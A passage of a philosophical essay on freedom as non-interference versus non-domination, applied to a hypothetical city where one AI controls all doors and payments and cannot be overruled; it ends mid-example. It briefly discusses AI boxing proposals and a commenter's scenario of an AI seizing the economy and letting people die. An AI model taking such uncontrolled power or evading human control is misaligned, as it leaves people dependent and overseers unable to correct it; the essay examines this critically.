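# Non-interference and non-domination as standards for powerful AI

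## Two ways to say when a power leaves people free

Non-interference and non-domination are two standards for judging whether a power leaves people free. Under non-interference, people are free to the extent that nobody obstructs their choices or is likely to. Under non-domination, people are free to the extent that no agent has uncontrolled power to interfere with them. Power is uncontrolled if the people subject to it cannot direct or check it. A police force that beats up demonstrators fails both standards. The standards can lead to different judgments about a power that could do a great deal to people but does nothing. For most of the debate's history, philosophers discussed that case with slaveholders, kings and colonial governments in mind. It now comes up for artificial intelligence, because a very capable AI might be able to interfere with almost anyone but never do so.

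### Room to act

Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) gave non-interference its best-known modern statement. Berlin thought that people confuse two questions when they talk about freedom. "Negative" liberty concerns how wide an area a person can act in without interference from others, and the wider the area, the freer the person. "Positive" liberty concerns who or what controls the person, and starts from the wish to be one's own master.

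On this account, only other people can take negative liberty away. Someone who cannot jump ten feet into the air, or who cannot read because of blindness, lacks an ability, not a freedom. Poverty is a harder case, because a person too poor to buy a loaf of bread is unfree only if other people's arrangements caused the poverty, and judging that requires a theory of how the economy works. Nobody's area of freedom can be unlimited, since people get in one another's way. Liberals such as John Locke, John Stuart Mill and Benjamin Constant therefore wanted a frontier around some minimum of private life that no authority may cross. Berlin said the exact position of that frontier is a matter for haggling.

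Good intentions do not excuse crossing this boundary. Berlin thought it wrong to block every door but one in front of a person, "no matter how noble the prospect upon which it opens". He also distrusted positive liberty because a ruler who claims to know what people's "real" selves want can coerce them and call the result freedom.

Berlin also saw that the negative standard is compatible with despotism. It concerns how much of people's lives is controlled, not who controls them, so a "liberal-minded despot" could allow his subjects a large measure of liberty. Even if he were unjust and cared little for virtue or knowledge, they would be freer than the citizens of a democracy that interfered more. Berlin granted that self-government may on the whole guard liberty better, but he considered this a fact about how governments tend to behave, not part of what liberty is.

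### Having no master

In *A Third Concept of Liberty* (2002), the historian Quentin Skinner replied that Berlin had missed an older kind of negative liberty, the absence of dependence. This idea comes from Roman law. The opening of the Digest, issued under the emperor Justinian, divides all men and women into the free and slaves, and defines slavery as subjection, contrary to nature, to someone else's dominion. A free citizen is *sui iuris*, able to act in their own right, while a slave is *in potestate*, in the power of a master. Skinner explained in an interview with 3:16 AM that the law had to begin with this contrast because it applied only to free persons.

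The central idea in the Roman view of liberty, as Philip Pettit (2026) describes it in *Domination and Subordination*, is that a slave (*servus*) lacks liberty because he depends on the will of a master (*dominus*), however much latitude the master allows. Roman historians applied the same idea to whole peoples. In Livy, a spokesman for the Greek cities describes true liberty as the condition of a people that can stand alone and does not depend on anyone else's will.

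Seventeenth-century English parliamentarians used this idea against the crown. Charles I had forced subjects to lend him money and had imprisoned some of them without showing cause, which is interference by any standard. Skinner is interested in their further objection to the king's prerogative itself, the discretionary right he claimed to do such things when he judged them necessary. If the king may take away liberties whenever he sees fit, his subjects hold them by his grace and not by right. Attacking a royal levy known as Ship Money in 1640, the pamphleteer Henry Parker asked how people who can only "presume well of our Princes" differ from the most abject slaves, a question that applies even if the prince is good.

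Thomas Hobbes answered in *Leviathan* (1651) that a man is free if nothing stops him from doing what he wants to do and is able to do. Skinner finds hardly any explicit statement of freedom as non-interference before that, and reads Hobbes's definition as a deliberate attempt to discredit the parliamentary one. The attempt succeeded. Jeremy Bentham, Henry Sidgwick and others adopted Hobbes's view, and the idea of freedom as independence nearly disappeared.

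Part of the case for reviving non-domination is psychological. Tacitus describes Roman senators under the emperor Tiberius competing to propose the most grovelling motions. In Skinner's reading, nobody had threatened them, and they grovelled simply because they knew they depended on the emperor. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Tiberius was dangerous. A defender of non-interference can say that the senators were responding to what he would probably do to them, which their standard already takes into account. Separating the two views requires an example in which nobody has reason to expect harm from the master.

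Pettit supplied the political theory to go with the history. He, Skinner and Frank Lovett are the best-known neo-republicans, philosophers who define political freedom as non-domination. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) describes freedom as not being subject to another's will, "even a benevolent other". Skinner holds that dependence restricts liberty when people are aware of it, while Pettit holds that someone who discovers only afterwards that another person had such power over them was less free all along. This difference will matter for powers people barely notice.

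### The kindly master

The neo-republicans' favourite test case is a well-meaning slaveholder. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry, the law lets him treat the people he enslaves more or less as he pleases. He could start whipping them on a whim, but he leaves them alone.

By the standard of non-interference, people enslaved by a master who mostly leaves them alone have some freedom, and more than people enslaved by an abusive master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a stranger consequence. Suppose an enslaved man studies his master's moods and gets better at staying on his good side, so the master interferes with him less and less. By this standard, the man becomes freer because he has learned to please his master.

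Under non-domination, the man is as unfree as before, even though his life may have improved, because the master can still do what he likes with him. A change in law or custom that cut the master's authority would make him freer, but only abolition would make him fully free. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that he hated slavery itself and "not its mere incidents". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) entry uses possible worlds to explain the principle that it is not enough for others to happen to leave us in peace, because we also need protection in the worlds where they would very much like to bother us.

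A defender of Berlin can grant that the kindly master's slaves suffer a terrible injustice but reply that injustice is different from unfreedom. Berlin's liberal despot could likewise be unjust without curbing anyone. A real master might also change his mind, or go bankrupt and sell his slaves, and the likelihood of future interference already reduces freedom as non-interference. So the example persuades partly because slavery is monstrous in so many ways, and readers may be reacting to more than the master's power alone.

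Suppose a colony's imperial rulers have unlimited authority but mostly don't use it. The colonists revolt and win, and their new government passes more laws than the empire did. By the standard of non-interference, independence has made them less free. Joseph Priestley gave the republican reply in 1769, when the American colonies were still lightly governed. He argued that the same power that let the people of England compel the colonists to pay one penny would let them compel the colonists to pay their last.

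Non-domination has an awkward case too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a community that regulates its members' lives in the smallest detail, through publicly known rules that leave officials no discretion. Nobody there has a master, but people have almost nothing left to choose, and most of us would hate to live there. That seems a good reason to give non-interference some value of its own, even if the republicans are right about the slaveholder.

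### Staying out as a safety standard

Non-interference has a practical appeal for people who design AI systems, because a list of things an AI must leave alone is much shorter than a complete account of what people value. Such an account is hard to write down, and nobody agrees on one. An AI that stays out of people's bodies, property and choices looks safe even if it has no information about what they want those things for.

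Bajgar and Horenovsky, in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, take the list from human rights law. They propose that all AI systems respect a minimal set of negative rights (rights against certain treatment), starting with those already widely accepted, such as the right to life and the protection of property. They leave out positive rights (claims to help or provision) because those duties naturally fall to the state.

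In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) gives a more abstract version. He defines a boundary as a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a computer network and a national border. He insists that these are more than conventions, because the separation is real and does not depend entirely on the living system's own judgement of where the boundary lies.

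Critch first used the idea in bargaining theory. Standard models of negotiation give each party a fixed fallback, the result it gets if talks fail. In practice, one side can damage the other's fallback. Treating the fallback as fixed makes sense only if the party has somewhere protected to retreat to, which for many people is home. Critch also claims in passing that whether AI causes human extinction depends heavily on whether boundaries like these hold around bodies and minds, and around the territories and networks that protect civilisation.

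Others made boundaries a target for AI design. The page *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* collects many of these proposals, and the most developed is by David Dalrymple (Davidad). His plan would keep a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in almost every domain, inside a box. People would take only plans for limited tasks from it, after verifying that each plan meets safety criteria, including that it does not violate the natural boundaries of human beings. His stated goal is to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", which he likes because it is far less ambitious than teaching a machine human values. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* supports this narrower goal by arguing that the first AI with general abilities needs to understand only as much of ethics as safety requires, and that the rest can come later.

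Davidad acknowledges that a system meeting only this minimum could probably protect people from violence and pandemics but not from cancer, because a tumour grows inside a person's own boundary and treating it would mean crossing that boundary. He is willing to accept this limit to avoid a catastrophe. Neither he nor Critch offers boundaries as a theory of political freedom, so it would be unfair to fault them for lacking one.

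Still, a commenter on the compilation raised a case that should worry anyone who relies heavily on the idea. An AI could take over the whole economy, wait until people have forgotten how to run things for themselves, then stop all maintenance and let them die, all without crossing anyone's boundary. The compiler replied that if the AI had agreed to support people, breaking the agreement would be a kind of theft and so a boundary violation. That may be right, but it only helps if the AI made such an agreement. The case also shows that respecting boundaries, at least when these are drawn around bodies and homes, is a narrower standard than non-interference. Removing one of a person's options counts as interference, and an AI that people rely on for everything can remove many options without touching anybody.

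Newer documents also focus on how an AI acts. The charter for *Apertus* (2025), an openly published language model, says under "Autonomy and Personal Boundaries" that the model should respect human agency, support independent judgement and avoid paternalistic interventions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) has a stricter rule, from November 2026, that an AI must not, on its own initiative and outside its authority, commit acts that grossly harm human life, dignity or fundamental rights, or that evade legitimate human control. The paper acknowledges that words like "harm" are too abstract for a machine to check, so it calls for a separate list of prohibitions for each kind of system, enforced by requiring permission before the system acts rather than by punishing it afterwards. The mention of human control is a step towards the republican concern with domination,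 but the rule forbids only certain acts, so an AI that holds enormous power still complies if it commits none of them.

### A city that has never had a door closed

Suppose a city has one capable AI clear every purchase and wage, control the locks on flats, offices and clinics, and run the trams and station barriers. The service is excellent, and in years of operation the AI has never refused a payment or stopped anyone from going where they wanted to go. But it could block anyone at any moment, and in the simplest version of the case, nobody in the city could overrule it or reopen a door it had locked.

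The AI has so far met every standard in the last few paragraphs. It has not interfered with people's bodies, homes or choices. If it is also very unlikely to change, the residents are about as free, by the standard of non-interference, as people in a city can be.

A republican would say that people in the same city go through each door by permission. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) brings into the debate about AI a line from Pettit, who writes that freedom takes more than open doors. There must also be "no doorkeeper" who can shut, block or hide a door with almost no consequences for themselves. In this city, one doorkeeper controls every door. The residents can only presume well of it, as Parker's subjects could only presume well of their princes. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even a superintelligence that reliably cared about people would be their master.

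The AI differs from the slaveholder in ways that may matter. It owns nobody, and the residents may have voted to install it. Software may not have a will that anyone could be subject to, and the company that maintains it may be the one that really controls the doors. Leaving these differences aside, are the residents free if every door in the city is open but one system can close them all?

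## What counts as domination

Whether the city's AI dominates the residents depends on how one defines domination. Gädeke's *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020), like much of the later debate, starts from the definition in Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997). On this definition, one agent has dominating power over another to the extent that (1) it is able to interfere with the other, (2) it can do so arbitrarily, and (3) the interference would affect at least some of the choices open to the other. Pettit has since reworded the second condition and spelled out a further one about what the dominator must know. Other philosophers think his list leaves out what makes domination wrong.

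### The capacity to interfere

Pettit defines a choice as a set of mutually exclusive options that are up to the person. On his account, another agent interferes by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the first three with a bicycle. Running over someone's bicycle removes the option of riding it. Slashing a tyre replaces that option with a worse one, riding it after a repair. Telling a gullible person that only idiots ride bicycles misrepresents the option.

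A penalty counts as replacing an option. If the city's AI added a surcharge to the tram fare of anyone on the way to a demonstration, it would replace the option of going with the option of going and paying extra. Pettit doesn't count an offer as interference if people can turn it down, because it adds an option and leaves the old ones in place. An offer they can't turn down reduces their freedom as a penalty would, even if they welcome it. Unlike Pettit, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer count only the removal of an option as interference, and Philippe Van Parijs doesn't require the interfering agent to act knowingly.

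The capacity has to be more or less ready for use. A villain who owns a gun but has left it at home has only potential power over the people in the park, as would an AI that could work the city's locks only after an upgrade nobody had installed. The capacity also has to belong to an agent. Storms and diseases block people's choices too, but they don't dominate anyone because they have no will. This section assumes for now that the city's AI is an agent in the relevant sense.

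The third condition ties domination to particular choices. In an example from Pettit, an employer has the power to fire a worker for speaking out for or against the government. At election time the employer lets the worker speak freely, but the worker still depends on the employer's permission. The same employer may have no power over where the worker lives or worships. Likewise, an AI that ran only the trams would dominate people's choices about travel but not their other choices.

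### From "arbitrary" to "uncontrolled"

Pettit at first defined arbitrary power as power that does not have to track the interests of the people subject to it. He judged those interests by what people avow or are ready to avow, not by what is objectively good for them. But in ordinary English an arbitrary decision is one made without good reason, so the definition seemed to imply that reasonable power cannot dominate. A city AI with an excellent reason for everything it did would then dominate nobody, which is the opposite of what Pettit meant. In *On the People's Terms* (2012) he described domination in terms of control instead, a change the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses.

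In his 2026 paper, Pettit distinguishes two phrases that some readers confuse. An "arbitrary power of interference" is an unchecked power to interfere. A "power of arbitrary interference" is, roughly, a power to interfere for bad reasons. Only the first is domination, and one can establish that it exists without judging anyone's reasons.

According to Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Pettit considers power controlled if its holder can interfere only on terms imposed by the person subject to it, in a direction that this person has the influence to determine. Republicans disagree about who must exercise the control. Some require the affected person to do so, directly or indirectly, as Lovett and Pettit (2019) report in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. Others also accept control by people who make common cause with that person, or by well-designed laws. A court that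 could reopen any door in the city might satisfy the second group, but the first would ask how a resident could get the court to act.

The strict reading is hard to apply to large populations, because hardly any individual literally controls a modern state. Pettit answers that each citizen needs a share of influence equal to everyone else's. That seems sensible, but if the share should be equal because that is fair, then the definition relies on a moral idea, and Pettit wanted a definition without any.

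### The key to the alcohol cabinet

If control is what matters, an agent can interfere without dominating. In an example from Pettit that Simpson retells, someone who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to the alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise not to return it until 24 hours after being asked. When the drinker asks for the key, the friend interferes by withholding it for a day, which removes an option. The friend doesn't dominate the drinker, though, because the drinker set the terms.

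If the friend instead keeps the key for the same 24 hours out of irritation, or out of a sincere belief that the drinker would be better off sober, then on Pettit's view the friend dominates the drinker.

The friend's promise is not enough to put the drinker in control. It binds only a friend who cares about keeping promises, and Pettit does not count a power-holder's good character as control. The drinker is in control only if they can get the key back, or have a locksmith open the lock, when the friend changes the terms. Similarly, a gambler who asks an AI to block their payments to betting sites controls the AI only if it cannot refuse when the gambler cancels the arrangement.

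Since interference and control can vary separately, the city has four versions.

| | Residents control the AI | Residents do not control the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI interferes | The AI shuts station barriers when platforms are dangerously full. Residents voted for this rule and can repeal it. Non-interference: less free. Non-domination: free. | The AI locks flats and stations as it sees fit, and nobody can reopen them. Both standards: unfree. |
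| The AI does not interfere | Every door is open, and residents can overrule or replace the AI. Both standards: free. | Every door is open, but if the AI locked one, nobody could reopen it. Non-interference: free. Non-domination: unfree. |

The standards disagree about the top left and the bottom right, which is the original city. In the top left, a commuter stuck behind a barrier has lost an option, however good the rule is, and Berlin would call that a loss of liberty. Pettit gives such losses some weight. He thinks non-interference is useful for comparing regimes that do equally well on domination, so of the two cities whose residents are in control, he could prefer the one with more open doors.

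### From one choice to a whole person

Power over where someone sits in a café matters less than power over where they live. Pettit accepts that dominating any choice may be somewhat bad, but his serious complaint is about dominating a person. This concerns the basic liberties, which are the choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as communicating, associating with others, moving house, making contracts and getting material resources.

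For Pettit, a basic liberty must also be one that everyone can have at once, which involves two requirements. People must be able to exercise it at the same time, which rules out a liberty to drive on whichever side of the road one likes. They must also still find it appealing when everyone exercises it, which rules out a liberty to address a meeting whenever one likes, since nobody would enjoy speaking while everyone else was speaking. Traffic rules and rules of debate replace these with liberties that everyone can use.

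The list of basic liberties changes with culture and technology. Nobody in ancient Rome needed to make electronic payments, but a resident of the imagined city who can't make them can't buy food or collect wages. The city's AI has power over basic liberties, even though each of its decisions concerns only one door or one payment.

On this account, a free person has adequate and equal security in the basic liberties. Security means more than a low risk of interference. A powerful agent interferes only if it wants to and its attempt succeeds. Suppose a kindly AI has a one in a thousand chance of ever wanting to lock a certain resident out, and would certainly succeed if it did. Suppose a hostile AI has an even chance of wanting to, but safeguards would stop it 499 times out of 500. The resident's risk is one in a thousand in both cases, so a standard based on the probability of interference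 treats them alike. Lovett and Pettit instead want protections that make non-interference as probable as possible if the powerful agent wants to interfere, however unlikely it is to want to. By this measure, the resident is much more secure with the hostile AI.

Because no protection is total, Pettit sets a threshold he calls the eyeball test. People have adequate security if they can look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. The test depends on people's reasons rather than their feelings, so a timid person with nothing to fear passes it, while someone who defies a tyrant still fails. Deferring to someone because one wants their affection doesn't affect the result.

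A person can pass the test without being completely insulated from other people. Trivial penalties don't matter, and Pettit thinks that social norms, or the prospect of ostracism, may be enough to keep richer people from using some of their powers. Free people can also be very unequal in wealth. One may travel by private plane and another by bus, as long as both can travel without anyone's permission.

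In the city, a resident who wants to criticise the tram service in public has reason to hold back if the AI could stop her wages and nobody could restore them. A defender of the AI will say her fear is unreasonable because the AI has never punished a critic and almost certainly never will. The eyeball test can't settle this disagreement, because one must decide whether power that will probably stay unused is a good reason for deference before one can apply the test.

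Domination also comes in degrees. Pettit lists five ways it can vary within a single choice. The power may be a passing opportunity or a lasting advantage. The dominator may or may not use it. The power may allow the dominator to remove an option, or only to make it more burdensome or misrepresent it. The obstacles to using the power may be few or many, and easy or hard to overcome. An AI that could delay a payment by an hour, and would set off an alarm if it did, has much less dominating power than one that could quietly cancel the payment for good.

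Pettit's remaining variable is how congenial the dominator finds intrusion. This seems to conflict with his view that a kindly master's dislike of cruelty makes no difference to his slaves' freedom. The two are consistent only if "uncongenial" means that the dominator can hardly bring himself to intrude. Simpson notes that Pettit does accept a psychological limit on the power-holder if it is disabling, as a phobia is.

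### What the dominator has to know

People can be dominated without knowing it, but a dominator must know about their power to interfere. In the 2026 paper, Pettit argues that someone who doesn't know they have the means to interfere in another's basic liberty has only a "material power". Strictly speaking, they can't interfere, because nobody can decide to use a power they don't know about.

Suppose a fault in the city's software would let any technician on the night shift lock any flat. While the fault goes unnoticed, no technician dominates anyone. When one of them finds it, she begins to dominate thousands of residents, even though nothing has changed for them. This result is odd, but Pettit can defend it. By domination he means dependence on someone's will, and the residents' access to their homes did not depend on the technician's will until she found the fault.

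The condition is harder to apply to software. The imagined AI is capable enough that it presumably knows what its locks do, but a simpler payment system might be able to leave a person without food and yet contain nothing that amounts to knowing this. Such a system would not dominate anyone, though a company that understood what it could do might. The system could still cut customers off by accident, so the absence of domination should not reassure them much.

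### The mugger in the park

Pettit counts a mugger as a dominator, and Gädeke thinks this leads to a dilemma. Suppose a man in a park points a gun at one visitor. If the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, he dominates everyone in range, including someone lying on the grass who hasn't noticed him. If he dominates only the visitor at gunpoint, domination is no different from interference. Under the awareness condition, he dominates only the people in range he has noticed, but then a visitor can escape domination by hiding behind a tree.

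Gädeke's solution is that domination needs the backing of social norms and practices, whether legal or informal. An ordinary mugger has only an opportunistic capacity to interfere, which depends on his gun and the lack of passers-by and vanishes when the police arrive. In a sexist society that treats the mugging of women as normal, the same man has robust power over women, because nobody who turns up will stop or punish him for robbing one. He dominates the women he has noticed in the park but not the men, although he could shoot either. His power depends on many other people who sustain these norms by acting on them or putting up with them, and Gädeke calls these people peripheral agents. Even a woman who avoids every such man remains subject to the norms themselves, which Gädeke calls systemic domination.

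The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a version in which the mugger has just escaped from slavery and robs an elderly slaveholder. The mugger has more power for the moment, but the law still treats him as property, so he is more plausibly the one who lives under domination.

Pettit accepts the contrast between passing and robust power but still counts both as control. In his view, structures such as sexist norms dominate only in the sense that they make it easy for particular people to dominate others. Gädeke has a good argument against counting the ordinary mugger as dominating his victim. If an opportunistic advantage were enough for domination, a can of pepper spray would seem to be enough to end it. To end domination, republicans want institutions that give everyone an equal status, not just a means of self-defense.

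On Gädeke's account, whether the AI dominates the city's residents depends on where its power comes from. Suppose the police arrest anyone who forces a door the AI has locked, and shopkeepers turn away anyone whose payment it has refused. Then many people sustain its power through norms that leave residents with no standing to object, which looks like domination in her sense. But suppose the AI could keep the doors shut by technical superiority alone, even with the whole city against it. Gädeke expressly leaves aside exceptionally powerful beings such as a deity or an alien, because she thinks of status and domination as social practices between humans. Among humans, she argues, nobody gets such robust power unless others at least tacitly allow it. A superintelligence that needed nobody's cooperation would be very close to the case she leaves aside.

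### Rules without a vote

In his early work, Frank Lovett set a lower bar for power that does not dominate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that power is not arbitrary if effective rules, procedures or goals reliably constrain it and everyone concerned knows what they are. The people subject to the power need not have any say in the rules.

Lovett imagines a group that rules a society for its own benefit and without constraint. The other groups are too weak to challenge it, so they ask only that it write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them impartially. The rulers agree, since the rules will favour them anyway. Lovett thinks this reduces domination. In 2010 he was willing to say that racial segregation in the American South, or apartheid in South Africa, might have ceased to be domination if officials had kept strictly to explicit rules.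 Both would still have been oppressive for other reasons.

Suppose the operator of the city's AI publishes every condition under which the AI may lock a door or refuse a payment, and independent judges can reverse any decision that breaks these rules. The residents had no vote on the rules. Lovett's view that their position has improved is hard to dispute, because they can now plan their lives and prove that a refusal was improper. On Pettit's view, they still live on terms that somebody else sets and may be able to rewrite.

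The philosopher Christopher McCammon calls power "deliberatively isolated" to the extent that only the power-holder's own view of what to do checks it. If a new law lets a man put his neighbour in the stocks but forbids whipping, the neighbour may still suffer, but the man no longer decides everything alone. A whole group's power can also be isolated, as when white southerners made the rules of segregation without giving a say to the people those rules held down. In the city, a published list would protect residents from a spiteful technician and from the AI's own judgement, but it would protect them much less from the company that writes it.

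Lovett also thought it mattered how hard it is to leave. A worker who can easily find an equally good job depends very little on the present boss. On this view, if residents could easily move to a nearby city with no such AI, the AI's power over them would be slight even with no rules at all. Most people with a job and a family can't move that easily. In later work, Lovett says that any public constraint on the ability to frustrate other people's choices might help reduce domination, which leaves room for both democratic control and much weaker measures.

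### A power to do wrong

Pettit and Lovett both try to define domination without first deciding what is right or wrong. By contrast, in the simplest moralised account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers as a first pass, one agent dominates another if it can wrong them with impunity. A slaveholder who tortures an enslaved man will face no consequences. If the enslaved man overpowers the slaveholder and tortures him, that may be wrong too, but he does it at terrible risk, so he isn't the dominator. The city's AI meets this definition because it could lock a sick person out of a clinic and nobody could hold it accountable.

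Suppose instead that the locks let the AI close a door only if there is a fire behind it, and that residents cannot overrule the AI or change the design. Under Pettit's definition, the residents are still subject to a power they don't control, though a small one, but under the moralised definition nobody dominates them, because shutting a door on a fire wrongs no one.

That result is attractive, but it depends on knowing what counts as a wrong. Several moralised accounts rely on people's basic or best interests, and others on the common good. Lovett objects that if we knew what the common good was, we would not need to worry separately about domination. But we would still need some way of making sure that the powerful kept serving it. The more serious difficulty is that people disagree about what is good for them. An AI that always had to act on the correct theory of human interests could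 count as dominating nobody, even though residents who rejected the theory had to live under it.

Relying on what people actually want also has a problem, because an AI might influence the residents until they welcomed every locked door. The locked doors would then not count as domination under an account based on the residents' wishes, but they still could under one based on their real interests.

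Some moralised accounts require more than the power to do wrong. The philosopher Eva Kittay, writing about people who look after dependants, holds that unequal power becomes domination only when it is abused. On her view, a carer who could infect a wound instead of cleaning it, but never would, dominates nobody. The city's AI could be defended in the same way, since it can shut any door but has never abused that power.

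## Whether power that is never used makes people less free

To say that the city's AI has never abused its power is a good defence only if unused power leaves people's freedom intact. Philip Pettit denies that it does. His best-known argument, in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), takes the first of these claims from Isaiah Berlin and adds the others:

- People can't make themselves free just by giving up a wish.
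- They can't make themselves free just by flattering someone who could stop them, either.
- If only interference, actual or likely, takes freedom away, then successful flattery does make people freer.
- So something besides interference must take freedom away, namely the uncontrolled power itself.

### Giving up tennis and keeping the doorkeeper sweet

Berlin himself made the point about wishes when objecting to Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes held that a locked tennis court makes someone unfree to play only if that person has formed the will to play. Moen (2023) explains in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality* that a person shut out of the court could then become free by ceasing to want to play. Later defenders of non-interference have avoided this result by holding that closing off an option reduces freedom whether or not anyone wants to take it. On their view, if the city's AI locked the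 courts, a resident who took up running instead would still be unfree to play tennis.

Pettit thinks Berlin should have gone further. If people cannot become free by changing their own minds, as when someone gives up tennis so that the lock no longer bothers them, Pettit sees no reason why they should become free by changing the doorkeeper's mind through flattery. In a line that Simpson quotes, he writes that people cannot free themselves by "cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet". Pettit argues that to rule out this "liberation by ingratiation", Berlin would have to ask for a world without doorkeepers, which is the republican standard.

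The comparison is imperfect because successful flattery opens the court, whereas giving up tennis leaves it locked. A defender of Berlin could therefore argue that flattery is degrading but does make people freer. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, the philosophers who have answered Pettit in most detail, instead agree that flattery makes nobody freer, but deny that their own standard implies otherwise.

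### What the flatterer still can't do

Their reply depends on how they define and count freedoms. Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, calls a person free to do something if and only if they are able to do it. A person is unfree to do it if they would be able to were it not for other people's actions or dispositions to act. It doesn't matter whether the person ever tries.

Suppose the AI has never locked the tennis courts but would lock them as soon as a certain resident came near. Because Kramer's definition takes dispositions into account, she is already unfree to play, even if she never goes there. An unused power therefore reduces people's freedom if it stays unused only because they take care not to provoke its use, but hardly at all if it would stay unused whatever they did.

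Carter and Kramer measure a person's overall freedom by looking at the combinations of options she can exercise together, either at the same time or one after another. Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, illustrates this with a highwayman who demands "your money or your life". The victim is free to keep either her money or her life, but not both.

Kramer applies the same idea to flattery, in an example that Moen retells. A bully called Barry stops Ernest from eating an apple, but will let him eat it later if Ernest flatters him in the meantime. Flattering Barry gives Ernest no new freedom. He was free from the start to flatter Barry and eat the apple later, and he never becomes free to eat it without flattering him.

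In a simplified count, Ernest has four combinations of options without Barry's demand, since he can flatter Barry or not and eat the apple or not. The demand removes one of them, eating without flattering. If Barry would enforce it only with probability *p*, Ernest can expect to have 4 − *p* combinations. Choosing to flatter Barry doesn't raise that number, because flattering and then eating was already one of the combinations. Kramer's actual measure is a more complicated fraction, but it is also based on combinations.

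Republicans present the enslaved man who learns to please his master as a problem for non-interference. He is in Ernest's position, because as long as the master would punish him for no longer pleasing him, he can't both stop and go unharmed. Similarly, a resident who wants to criticise the city's trams can't both do so and keep her wages if the AI would cut them off in response. She is therefore less free even if she stays quiet and the AI never cuts off her pay.

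This reply answers Pettit's argument in most of the cases that make the argument persuasive, but one case remains. The master might grow so fond of the man that he would leave him alone even if the flattery stopped. The missing combination would then become available again, *p* would fall almost to zero, and Carter and Kramer would have to say that the master hardly restricts the man any more. Pettit would say that the man is as unfree as before. Their disagreement here no longer depends on flattery, only on whether a power makes someone less free when its holder will almost certainly not use it.

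Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson had argued with Pettit over the same point a few years earlier. In *Freedom from Fear* (2007), they proposed that people are unfree in proportion to the likelihood of interference, since nobody can be protected against every possible interference. Pettit again objected, in *Freedom and Probability* (2008), that people could then free themselves by ingratiation. He wants institutions that make uncontrolled interference "inaccessible", by which he means outside the other agent's power rather than "sufficiently improbable". Goodin and Jackson's proposal is open to the ingratiation objection if unfreedom depends only on how likely interference is once the flattery has begun. Carter and Kramer avoid the objection because they also count what would happen if the flattery stopped.

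Defenders of the probability view concede, as Goldwater notes in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, that on their view a slave's exposure to interference is a matter of probability and contingent fact. Boccacci challenges the view with two examples from another critic, Harbour. If Mussolini really did make the trains run on time, some Italians may have had more freedom of movement under him than after his fall. A slave with a generous, undemanding master might have more options than she would after her release, if she had no skills and faced destitution. Defenders of the view can accept both results without defending dictatorship or slavery, since people can have grave complaints about things other than how much freedom they have. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, says that he and Kramer were disputing the meaning of freedom, not whether republican policies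 are acceptable.

### A giant in the hills and a nurse at the bedside

Kramer's counterexample to Pettit is a gentle giant. In Boccacci's retelling, she is born in a village and is strong and intelligent enough to subject everyone else there to her will. She loathes the idea, so she moves to distant hills to avoid meeting anyone. Kramer adds that such power needn't be physical, since someone's lineage or talents might attract a crowd of loyal followers if he allowed it. As long as such a person is firmly unwilling to take advantage of his superiority, nobody has to adjust their behaviour to suit him, and Kramer thinks it distorts the situation to say he has severely curtailed his neighbours' freedom.

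The villagers do seem to have lost nothing because of the giant, but this is easier to accept because she has left and they don't need anything from her. The city's AI processes every wage payment and opens every clinic, so the residents depend on what it does each day as well as on what it refrains from doing. If the giant came back and controlled the only well, it would be less obvious that the villagers had lost nothing.

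If the giant's loathing is as disabling as a phobia, Pettit can agree with Kramer that she dominates nobody, because he makes an exception for limits that disabling. But Kramer says only that the probability of serious encroachment is "practically nil", which describes someone who could interfere but won't. Pettit therefore has to say that she dominates the villagers, which few people would believe.

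Boccacci quotes an example by the philosopher Boudewijn de Bruin in which Sue can get to her flat only by lift. Tania stands in front of the button, and neither Sue nor any law could make her move, but she always steps aside as soon as Sue approaches. In another world, everything is the same except that Tania doesn't exist. Sue can press the same buttons in both worlds, so de Bruin says that she has the same freedom from interference in both but more republican freedom in the world without Tania. Readers who would rather live in the building without Tania can test why by supposing it certain that she will always step aside. If they no longer have that preference, they were worried about what she might do. If some of the preference remains because Sue still needs Tania's permission to get home, dependence seems to matter to them apart from any risk.

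Friedman (2008), in *Pettit's civic republicanism and male domination*, objects that if the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, then devoted caregivers are dominators. Someone who looks after a small child or a frail parent has an enormous capacity to interfere with them, often with nobody watching. This result would be awkward for any theory, but especially for one meant to help explain male domination, since women do most of the world's caregiving.

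Republicans can reply that a carer's power can be controlled. Relatives and inspectors visit, and an adult patient may be able to ask for another nurse. This reply works better for a hospital ward than for a parent alone at home with a baby, because the baby can't ask for anything and an inspector may arrive too late. No check can remove a carer's whole capacity to harm without also removing the care, because anyone who can give an injection can give the wrong one. So republicans must either accept that some domination exists in most homes and is worth tolerating, or say that domination requires more than the capacity to harm. Eva Kittay says it requires actual abuse, but then a kindly slaveholder doesn't dominate his slaves, which no republican could accept.

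### Ana's 2% and Ben's 0.01%

An example with invented figures shows how the two sides would rank real arrangements. Ana lives in a town where officials in a payments office can refuse anyone's payments. She has a 2% chance of a refusal each year, and she can appeal to a tribunal that the office has to obey. Ben lives in the city, where the AI has a 0.01% chance of blocking his payments each year. If it does, he can't appeal and nobody can overrule it.

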